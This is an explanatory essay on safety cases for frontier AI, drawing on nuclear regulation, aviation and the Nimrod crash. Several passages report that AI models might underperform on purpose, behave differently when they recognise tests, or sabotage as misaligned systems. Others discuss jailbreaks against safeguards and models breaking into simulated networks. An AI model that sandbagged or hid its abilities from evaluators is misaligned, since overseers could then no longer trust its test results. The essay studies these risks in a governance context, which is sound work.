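# "Safety cases for frontier AI" (Buhl et al., 2024) and the use of safety cases in AI governance

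## What a safety case is and how nuclear power and aviation use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. Operators of British nuclear plants have written safety cases for decades, and a regulator reads them before allowing a plant to be built or run. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed that companies developing frontier AI do something similar. Frontier AI here means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. The paper's central claim is that safety cases would be worthwhile for the highest-risk systems, both inside a company, where managers must decide whether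 to release a system, and in regulation, where an official must judge whether the company has done enough. The risks it considers include catastrophes that cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

When "Safety cases for frontier AI" was written, 16 companies had promised to publish a safety framework before an international AI summit in 2025. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier systems. Four companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Magic. The frameworks listed dangerous abilities to test for and the level of ability at which the company would add protections, but they generally did not explain why a system below that level was safe enough to release.

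Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested safety cases as the remedy in March 2024, before GovAI did. They defined a safety case as "a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. The same year, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, report both developments in their critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They point out that the two proposals have the same justification, which is that safety cases have already served other dangerous industries.

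### An argument about an outcome

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors to look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Its guide, *Safety cases*, gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and expected faults. The evidence might be laboratory tests, calculations and the record of similar reactors. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a test of the fuel's casing at a certain temperature supports the claim only if the operator can also show that the reactor will stay below that temperature.

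In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and following good procedure counts only as far as it supports that conclusion. Test results alone show what the developer measured but leave the reader to guess whether it was enough. A checklist can omit a hazard, so a developer can complete every item and still build something dangerous.

A safety framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case applies to one system. Buhl and colleagues expect a safety case to show that the system complied with the framework, for example by scoring below a threshold. The developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a system that stays below its limits poses no unacceptable risk.

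The developer bears the burden of proof. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. So if testers look for a dangerous ability in an AI system and don't find it, the developer still has to show that the tests would have found the ability if the system had it.

### From design rules to argued cases

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act, passed that year, still forbids anyone to install or operate a nuclear plant without a licence. In most other hazardous industries at the time, companies assured safety by following design rules for the product. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach in parts of the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to examine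 the safety of their own systems comprehensively, since a company could stop once it had met them. Safety cases spread as the alternative and were later adopted in defence, medical care and self-driving cars.

*Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's technical archive, contrasts standards with assurance cases, a wider term that covers safety cases and similar cases for other properties such as security. Standards essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce, whereas an assurance case adds an explicit argument for why that evidence suffices. The hope was that having to write this argument would change behaviour. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wanted safety case regimes to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks".

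### How a nuclear safety case works

The operator writes and owns the safety case. It may hire contractors, but its own staff must understand the argument well enough to run the plant by it, and the people who will use the document should help prepare it. Every site licence carries 36 standard conditions, and condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. In practice the case is a hierarchy of documents, with a summary report at the top, reports on individual facilities below it, and analyses, test data and training records at the bottom. The plant's operating limits, maintenance schedule and emergency plans are all drawn from the case.

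ONR assesses the safety case and gives or withholds permission at more than one stage. According to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, it must be satisfied with the safety case for the proposed installation before it grants a licence. After that come hold points, stages beyond which work may not proceed without permission. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) says the first is usually the pouring of concrete for the reactor's buildings. ONR releases that hold point after it has assessed a safety report written for the particular site. Where ONR has imposed a hold point under its licensing powers, only its formal consent lifts it. A layout that rules out safe operation is very expensive to correct once the concrete has set, so the operator must show that the layout allows safe operation before pouring begins. At the design stage, much of the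 case is a statement of intent, and the operator adds arguments and evidence as the plant is built.

Operators must then keep the case accurate for as long as the plant exists, including while it is being dismantled. They revise it when they modify equipment or learn from an incident, and review it in full at least every ten years unless they can give ONR a robust reason to wait longer. The review covers the plant's ageing, changes in standards since the last review, and whether the organisation still has the staff and skills it needs. An operator that cannot justify running the plant until the next review must have an adequate case for the time being and a plan for shutting down.

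Feakins and colleagues think the AI proposals have missed this. As they see it, AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release, on the ground that testers found nothing wrong with it. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. This criticism fits Clymer's proposal, which concentrates on deployment decisions, better than it fits GovAI's. Buhl and colleagues say that developers in some industries begin the safety case before they build and keep updating it, and they suggest that AI developers use one throughout a system's life, though their main example is deployment.

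After some sixty years of using safety cases, the nuclear industry is still trying to stop them from turning into paperwork for the regulator, and AI companies that copied its practice would inherit this problem. John Fingleton, whom the British Prime Minister appointed to review nuclear regulation, found that safety cases had grown so long and technical that people could not "see the wood for the trees". In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, he blamed operators who overcomplicate their documents to avoid challenge from the regulator, and consultants who profit from the complexity. He recommended shorter cases, written for the operator's own use. ONR accepted the diagnosis. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single guide to replace two older ones, and described the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use to run plants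 safely.

### Three regions of risk

British regulators use numbers to help define "safe enough". In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the safety authorities publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The resulting scheme divides risks into three regions. In the top region, risks are so high that the regulator would forbid the activity unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it. In the bottom region, risks are broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not press anyone to reduce them. In the middle region, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The law therefore requires the operator to adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

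For a member of the public, the upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower boundary is 1 in a million. Large accidents have separate boundaries because people object more to one accident that kills a hundred people than to a hundred separate deaths. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) sets these boundaries for all accidents at a site that would expose people to radiation and kill 100 or more, either immediately or through later cancers.

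| Region | Yearly chance of an accident killing 100 or more | ONR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 100,000 (the "basic safety level") | Considers enforcement, up to closing the plant |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million | Asks whether the operator could reasonably do more |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 10 million (the "basic safety objective") | Checks that the argument is valid and seeks no further improvement |

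The upper figure goes back to the Barnes report of 1990 on the proposed Hinkley Point C plant. Neither figure is a legal limit. The duty to reduce risk continues below the lower one, so an operator who can cheaply make a very safe plant safer must do it. ONR also warns inspectors against arguing over small numerical differences. Refining a calculation until the result falls below the figure doesn't make the plant safer. Inspectors treat the figures as approximate, take a pessimistic view of any estimate that only just passes, and put more weight on sound engineering practice than on the calculated number.

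In his review, Fingleton criticised some of these targets as far too strict, chiefly those for everyday radiation doses. One was less than a hundredth of the dose an average person in Britain receives each year, mostly from natural sources and medical care. He complained that operators and inspectors treated the "objectives" as goals to reach, although ONR meant them as a guide to where inspectors could stop their scrutiny. In a consultation that opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming them "regulatory focus levels" and relaxing several of the dose figures. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) leaves the two figures for accidents killing 100 or more people unchanged. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and to revisit the risk figures once a government panel on tolerable risk had reported.

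### Aviation is a weaker precedent

Buhl and colleagues name aviation, along with nuclear power, as an industry where safety cases are common, which is true of part of aviation. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, including military aircraft. One of these aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in 2006 despite having a safety case. Air traffic services also use safety cases. Under European rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU, a provider that wants to change its air traffic system must supply a documented argument that the change will meet its safety criteria.

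Regulators approve civil airliners differently. The manufacturer shows that the design complies with detailed airworthiness rules, some of which set failure-rate targets. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which American and European guidance puts at around one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would suffer any given failure of this kind about once in 330,000 years. Manufacturers analyse hazards to show that they meet the target, but the rules do not require a single argument that the whole aircraft is safe enough.

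Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, described aviation software as still assured by the older method of following standards, rather than by a safety case. The main standard, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, such as checking that each requirement is accurate and unambiguous, but doesn't explain why meeting them all makes the software safe. Rushby thought the method seemed to work, because he knew of no aircraft incident caused by programmers implementing a requirement wrongly, though in several the requirement itself was at fault. A safety case might catch faulty requirements, since its author has to explain why the requirements are the right ones, but that is a conjecture. The good safety record of airliners can't be credited to safety cases, because airliner certification mostly doesn't use them. Aviation is therefore only a partial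 precedent for the GovAI proposal, while nuclear power is a solid one.

### Whether safety cases work

Even the solid precedent shows only that regulators trust safety cases, not that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this. They cite a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues, which found that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, and a 2021 paper by Habli and colleagues, which acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report a concern, raised by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others, that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, so a poor one gives false assurance.

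Practitioners' opinion deserves some weight because they have seen what a safety case turned up in their own plants. But they also write and review safety cases for a living, and they rarely see what the same plant would have been like without one. Better evidence is hard to get because the accidents in question are so rare. If ten nuclear sites were all exactly at ONR's upper boundary, together they would have one accident killing 100 or more people every 10,000 years on average. Forty years would very likely pass without such an accident even if the true risk were ten times higher.

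Britain's nuclear industry has an excellent safety record, as Fingleton acknowledges. But it also has licences, resident engineering expertise, long-established standards and inspectors who can close a plant, and nobody has established how much of the record is due to the safety case and how much to everything else. ONR, the regulator, writes in its draft principles that a safety case "does not by itself ensure the safety of an installation"; the operator has to carry out what the case requires.

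## Writing a safety case for a frontier AI system

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: scope, objective, argument and evidence. They illustrate these by sketching a case for a hypothetical model that anyone can use through a free online account. They don't claim the sketch would be sound, even for 2024 systems, but it is specific enough to test.

### Scope

The scope specifies which system the case covers and under what conditions. In the sketch, the developer describes a one-trillion-parameter network, its training, and its safeguards, including an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff.

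The developer must also say which later changes the case covers. Users find better prompts and connect models to tools such as web browsers, so a model can become more capable after release even if its developer does nothing. The sketch therefore allows for one year of such improvement and some further training. Beyond these limits, the developer must write a new case.

A safety case with a narrow scope is easier to defend, because a developer can examine one application fairly thoroughly, but nobody can examine everything that millions of people might do with a general-purpose model. Developers will still want a broad scope, because a widely available model earns more and does more good. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) points out that a developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have copies of it, so a safety case for an openly released model has to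 cover risks further into the future.

The allowance for improvement is a forecast, and if it is too low, the safety case can stop being valid without anyone noticing. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring after release and to specify in advance which events would require them to revise the case, such as a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

### Objective

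The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly probability of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10 million. British nuclear inspectors use the same figure for accidents that kill 100 or more, but as the point at which they stop asking for improvements, while in the sketch it is the maximum acceptable risk. The sketch's objective also excludes some catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage but kills nobody.

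The paper doesn't work out what it would take to support this figure. The calculations below are an illustration, not the paper's own.

If the developer relied on experience alone, it would need about 30 million system-years without such an event to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10 million a year. A thousand models running for a thousand years would provide only one million system-years.

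Suppose the developer is 99% sure that its argument is sound, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is unsound. The 1% chance of error then adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, which equals the whole allowance even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound.

A record without incidents is not enough to support a safety case, because it will always be far too short. A more precise risk estimate is not enough either if the doubt is about the reasoning behind it. The case has to rest on evidence that the model lacks an ability the harm requires, or that a particular safeguard would prevent the harm. It also needs evidence that the reasoning is right, such as failed attempts by outsiders to refute it. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong in only one in 10,000 cases. However,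 arguments that rely on the same tests may well fail together.

A month after the GovAI paper, Goemans and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, replaced the numerical threshold with the objective that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They think a number would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver. That is honest, but it leaves the reader to decide what "unacceptable" means. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use such broad objectives, or stand-ins such as capability thresholds, and later ones to measure risk directly. A developer could also compare its system with something familiar, as makers of self-driving cars do when they argue that a car is at least as safe as a human driver.

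### Argument

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that evidence can support. It can fail because one of those claims is false, or because the claims are all true but together don't show that the objective is met.

Buhl and colleagues adopt four kinds of argument that Joshua Clymer distinguished in a 2024 proposal. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm, even if it tries. In a control argument, the developer claims that measures around the system prevent it from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it reliably won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have checked the system and found it safe.

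The sketch uses an inability argument. The developer lists the abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, called "red lines", and shows that the model has none of them. If the list omits one, the conclusion can be false even if every claim in the case is true.

Goemans and colleagues work out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. They first separate familiar attacks from novel ones. For familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

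Nobody can test the claim about infrastructure on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real activity. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how real non-experts and apprentices score with nothing but an internet search. The claim holds if the system scores below the apprentice level on both sets and the tasks are good stand-ins.

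Goemans and colleagues also list what could defeat each step. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly on. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. Another weakness is the advice to test at least the "easiest" risk models. It assumes that a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones, but the order of difficulty may differ between models and people. A model could fail a beginner's exercise and still be useful to an expert.

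The template treats every claim as either true or false, which the paper presenting it lists as a problem for later research. This matters because small doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be 99.9% sure of each claim. Developers can rarely justify that much confidence in a claim about what a test score means in the real world.

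### Evidence

In the sketch, the developer attaches a report on how it identified the risks, the results of consulting named experts about the red lines, test results with the code needed to rerun the tests, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release. Reviewers would judge whether each item supports its claim and repeat some of the tests.

The hardest thing to show is that a model failed a test because it lacks the ability. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or a little training on similar tasks. For the most serious attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. Even this may not be enough, because a state could have private data on software flaws that would train the model better than any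 data the evaluators have.

A model might also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main protection was to train the model on examples of success, which would make it hard for a model that was hiding an ability to keep failing. Buhl and colleagues worried that future systems might change their behaviour to pass tests, and concluded that safety cases may increasingly need evidence from the model's internals or its training.

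Doubt about what these tests show has since grown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, starting with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

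### Inability arguments in 2026

Buhl and colleagues predicted that inability arguments would work for early safety cases but stop working as models crossed successive capability thresholds. This has happened in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its model Astra the first "Critical" cyber rating the company has given, according to the news site OODA Loop. The rating applies to models that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a hard target from a general instruction.

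The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided independent evidence of such ability in December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, and its builders did not plant a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. The institute described the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

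Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also stresses three caveats: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders and the head start make the result less impressive. Switching off the safeguards is not an objection here, because an inability argument has to hold without any safeguards.

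A forecast in a safety case could underestimate how quickly AI capabilities will improve. A model first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the pace of change surprised the institute.

Biology is less clear-cut. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty". In November, the company judged that the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was still below the higher one.

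Mowshowitz (2026), who writes commentary on AI, quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had teams use the model to work on difficult scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, and complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. That is a serious gap by the standards of the cyber template, which requires the developer to state and justify a pass mark.

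The forecast has therefore come true for cyberattacks and known weapons, while an inability argument still holds, with some uncertainty, for novel weapons. The leading companies now depend on safeguards to release their best models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, and that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer the Fable version to everyone.

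### Arguing from safeguards

Assuring the safety of a system with seriously dangerous abilities is one of two technical challenges that Buhl and colleagues identify. Nobody in 2024 knew how to do this, and users had found existing safeguards easy to get around. "Safety cases for frontier AI" argues that a developer who can't write an adequate safety case for such a system shouldn't deploy it.

Safeguards have improved, but a refusal rate alone is weak evidence about risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The resulting risk depends on how many successes the attacker needs and whether OpenAI's account monitoring would catch them first.

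Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure time instead. Their imaginary developer already knows that the model could help with a serious attack, so an inability argument is not available. The developer hires skilled people to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. It then estimates the yearly risk:

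risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with and without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards lower this added risk by slowing attackers down. If an attack takes 100 hours with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another 300, an attacker needs 400 hours to reach the same chance of success, and fewer people will spend that long.

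This case depends on what the developer does after release. Its testers keep looking for new jailbreaks, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a response within one month would come in time.

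The method shows what a developer would have to find out, but many of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, whose attacks take weeks or months, and leaves faster attacks as an open question. Zero Energy shows why speed matters, because a month is far too long to respond if a model can break into a company network in an afternoon, although real defenders would probably slow it down.

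### Using the case to shape the design

Feakins and colleagues object to writing the safety case once the model is finished. They describe how engineers in other industries first try to remove a hazard. If the engineers can't, they reduce it, and then someone has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this to a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The developer can't remove all of that knowledge because it comes from the training data, and there is too much data to clean. So the developer trains the model to refuse, adds further protection because refusal training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also outline a safety case with separate branches for development, deployment and the period after release.

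Buhl and colleagues likewise tell developers to outline the argument during development and use it to choose safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data. The outline would also show where evidence is missing while there is still time to collect it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper discusses these steps but say it does so only briefly. Their criticism is fair for the worked examples. No evidence in the GovAI sketch concerns a decision about how to build the model, and Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for deployment decisions.

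Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in the cyber template's argument for one of its claims, that the system poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks. The developer supports this claim with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline, but no argument connects the evidence to the claim. Such an argument would have to show that the developer can notice and stop a new kind of attack before it does serious damage. This missing step is also the most doubtful one, because Goemans and colleagues concede elsewhere in the template that the damage might come first.

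Systematic hazard analysis is one remedy. Goemans and colleagues mention System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, helped to develop. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and what information they act on, then ask how each control action could lead to harm if it were late, incorrect or missing. For the emergency plan, they would ask who can shut the model down, what those people would need to see first, and what might make them hesitate. A developer can do this before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. The analysis can't prove that the list of hazards is complete, but it lets reviewers see how the developer arrived at it.

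The other technical challenge in the paper is agreeing on methods like these. Goemans and colleagues still don't know how many kinds of test are enough, or how to tell whether they have found every important risk. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute have listed open problems, including what the main claim of a safety case should be, how to set out the argument, and how far current training encourages models to deceive. Feakins and colleagues discuss this list. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases before anyone has settled such questions, because practice will help settle them, but they advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

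## Reviewing a safety case and deciding on it inside a company

Until someone else has checked it, a safety case is only the developer's own account of why its system is safe. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a designated team writes the case, a separate internal team or an outside organisation reviews it, and senior management then decides whether to go ahead with, for example, a training run or a release.

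### Who reviews the case and what they check

Buhl and colleagues want different parts of the company to write the case, review it and try to refute it. They suggest dividing the work using the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for managing risk in companies. In this model, the staff who run an activity manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance challenge how those staff do so, and internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangement works. An AI company could have its research staff write the case, its risk specialists review it, and its auditors check that the specialists were free to object.

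The reviewer has to judge whether the scope rests on reasonable assumptions. If the developer chose the objective, the reviewer also has to judge whether that objective is strict enough. Most of the work is checking whether the claims, if true, would show that the objective is met, and whether the evidence supports each claim. For example, a high refusal rate doesn't show that a persistent attacker would fail, and the rate may be misleading if the test requests were cruder than those a determined criminal would write. The reviewer should also rerun a selection of the tests, because mistakes in how the developer ran them may not be visible in a summary.

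A good reviewer needs independence, expertise and time, and few candidates have all three. An outside ethics board is independent but may have little time and little experience with frontier models. An internal safety team knows the models but works for the company that wants to release them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies start by giving advice and later gain the power to make decisions. Outsiders can help by auditing part of the evidence, answering a specific question for the reviewer, or reviewing the whole case for the board.

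### What a company gains and what it pays

A safety case documents that a system complies with the company's safety framework and justifies the framework's limits. It also lets the company write a more flexible framework. Nobody can list today the exact safeguards that a model will need in three years, but a company can promise that its safeguards will be sufficient and use a safety case to show that they are. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the AI Security Institute, likewise presents safety cases as a way of turning a framework's plans into action. However, "sufficient" is easier to reinterpret under commercial pressure than a list of named safeguards, so the reliability of the promise depends on how well the safety case is reviewed.

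The main benefit of a safety case for managers is that it collects in one document the evidence they would otherwise get as separate test reports. It explains to readers who don't work with the model what each result means. If a safeguard stops working after release, staff can trace which claims depended on it. If two experts disagree about a release, they can find the claim they disagree about. A company can also show the case to customers and governments to earn their trust.

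Buhl and colleagues identify two kinds of cost. A safety case requires a high standard of risk management, which is expensive for companies that don't yet meet it, and someone has to keep the records and write the argument. They expect the first cost to be small for companies that already honour their safety commitments, and they think templates and shared standards can reduce the second. Joshua Clymer has since said, less optimistically, that companies could produce comprehensive cases but that publishing them is more work than it's worth. Neither cost includes what a company loses if the review goes badly and it has to delay a product, which its managers would probably mind most.

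### How review failed on the Nimrod

In 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case should have identified this danger, and Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance to prevent the accident.

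The safety case had an author, an independent adviser and a decision-maker, and all three failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis but left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard around the duct. It still gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without reading the reports properly. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and signed off the work without checking it carefully.

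Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than thirty years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson argues that the format encourages this mistake through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, so that they look for ways it could fail.

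AI developers can also be tempted to reason from a good record. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases its claim that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment partly on its experience with earlier models. That experience is legitimate evidence, and Anthropic adds evidence from training and behavioural tests. But a new model may be able to do things that its predecessors could not, so a reviewer should ask whether the other evidence would be enough to support the claim.

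### Risk cases

Buhl and colleagues take up a remedy that Clymer and his co-authors proposed. A third party writes a risk case, a document arguing that the system is unsafe, and the decision-maker reads it alongside the safety case. The risk case's author has a reason to look for hazards the safety case omits and tests that make the system look safer than it is. Most of the Nimrod's hazards were unresolved, which would have given the author of a risk case an obvious place to start.

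Risk cases are not standard practice, and critics object that safety engineers have considered and rejected them. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on danger, but he wanted to improve the safety case, not add a second document opposing it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case". British nuclear operators still write one case, which the regulator's inspectors challenge.

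This history is a reason not to replace the safety case with a risk case. Failing to prove that a system is dangerous does not show that it is safe, and relying on a critic to prove danger would move the burden of proof away from the developer. The history is weaker evidence against using both, because nuclear inspectors have powers, experience and a long list of known hazards, and an AI company's internal reviewers may have none of these. A risk case would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it would give managers something to compare with their own staff's account.

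### Deciding before the methods are ready

The GovAI paper advises against relying on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but also against deploying a sufficiently dangerous system without an adequate safety case, and these two rules are hard to combine. Buhl and colleagues defend the second rule by saying that a company needs reasonable confidence before deploying such a system, and they find it hard to imagine good grounds for confidence that nobody could write down.

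The two rules are compatible if a safety case counts more in stopping a release than in permitting one. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is unsafe, and that an immature review passes 95% of safe systems but also 40% of unsafe ones. A system that fails this review has a 57% chance of being unsafe. A system that passes still has about a 4.5% chance, which is about half the original figure and far too high when the possible harm is catastrophic. Managers should therefore take a failed review very seriously and treat a pass as one of several conditions for release.

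Today, the decision depends largely on what the model can do. If tests show convincingly that it lacks dangerous abilities, even a rudimentary safety case is useful, because writing it may expose a gap and a mistake would probably do limited harm. If the model has those abilities, the paper's rule requires the company to withhold it until the company can justify its safeguards. The company may be able to write an adequate case for a narrower release, for example to a few vetted customers whose use it can monitor. It should not release the model without a good safety case just because nobody yet knows how to write one.

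This leaves the company to decide what "adequate" means while it is under pressure to release. Buhl and colleagues recognise that experts will disagree about the standard and want the industry to agree on one, but they don't set one.

### What companies do now

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers write safety cases for their next generation of systems and that they commit to not deploying future generations until a case has passed internal review. They also recommend that companies start each case early, keep it up to date, train people for this work, show their cases to governments and other outsiders (with redactions if necessary), and work together on methods.

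Google DeepMind has come closest to the commitment on deployment. Feakins and colleagues note that both it and Anthropic included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. However, the requirement applies only once Google DeepMind has judged that a model is over a threshold, so a model wrongly judged to be below it would not need a safety case. Under the GovAI paper's proposal, the company would also have to argue for that judgement in a safety case.

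Anthropic has published more of its reasoning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems. METR and a separate stress-testing team inside Anthropic both saw the redacted passages, and Anthropic (2025) asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of a later sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

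The August 2026 report has the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment contains eight main claims, including that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough. A reviewer can dispute that claim directly, whereas a plain list of test results would have left it as an unstated assumption. But the report covers several models that Anthropic was already using, so it is closer to a regular review of the company than to a safety case used to make a decision about one system. Anthropic reviews models separately before using them internally.

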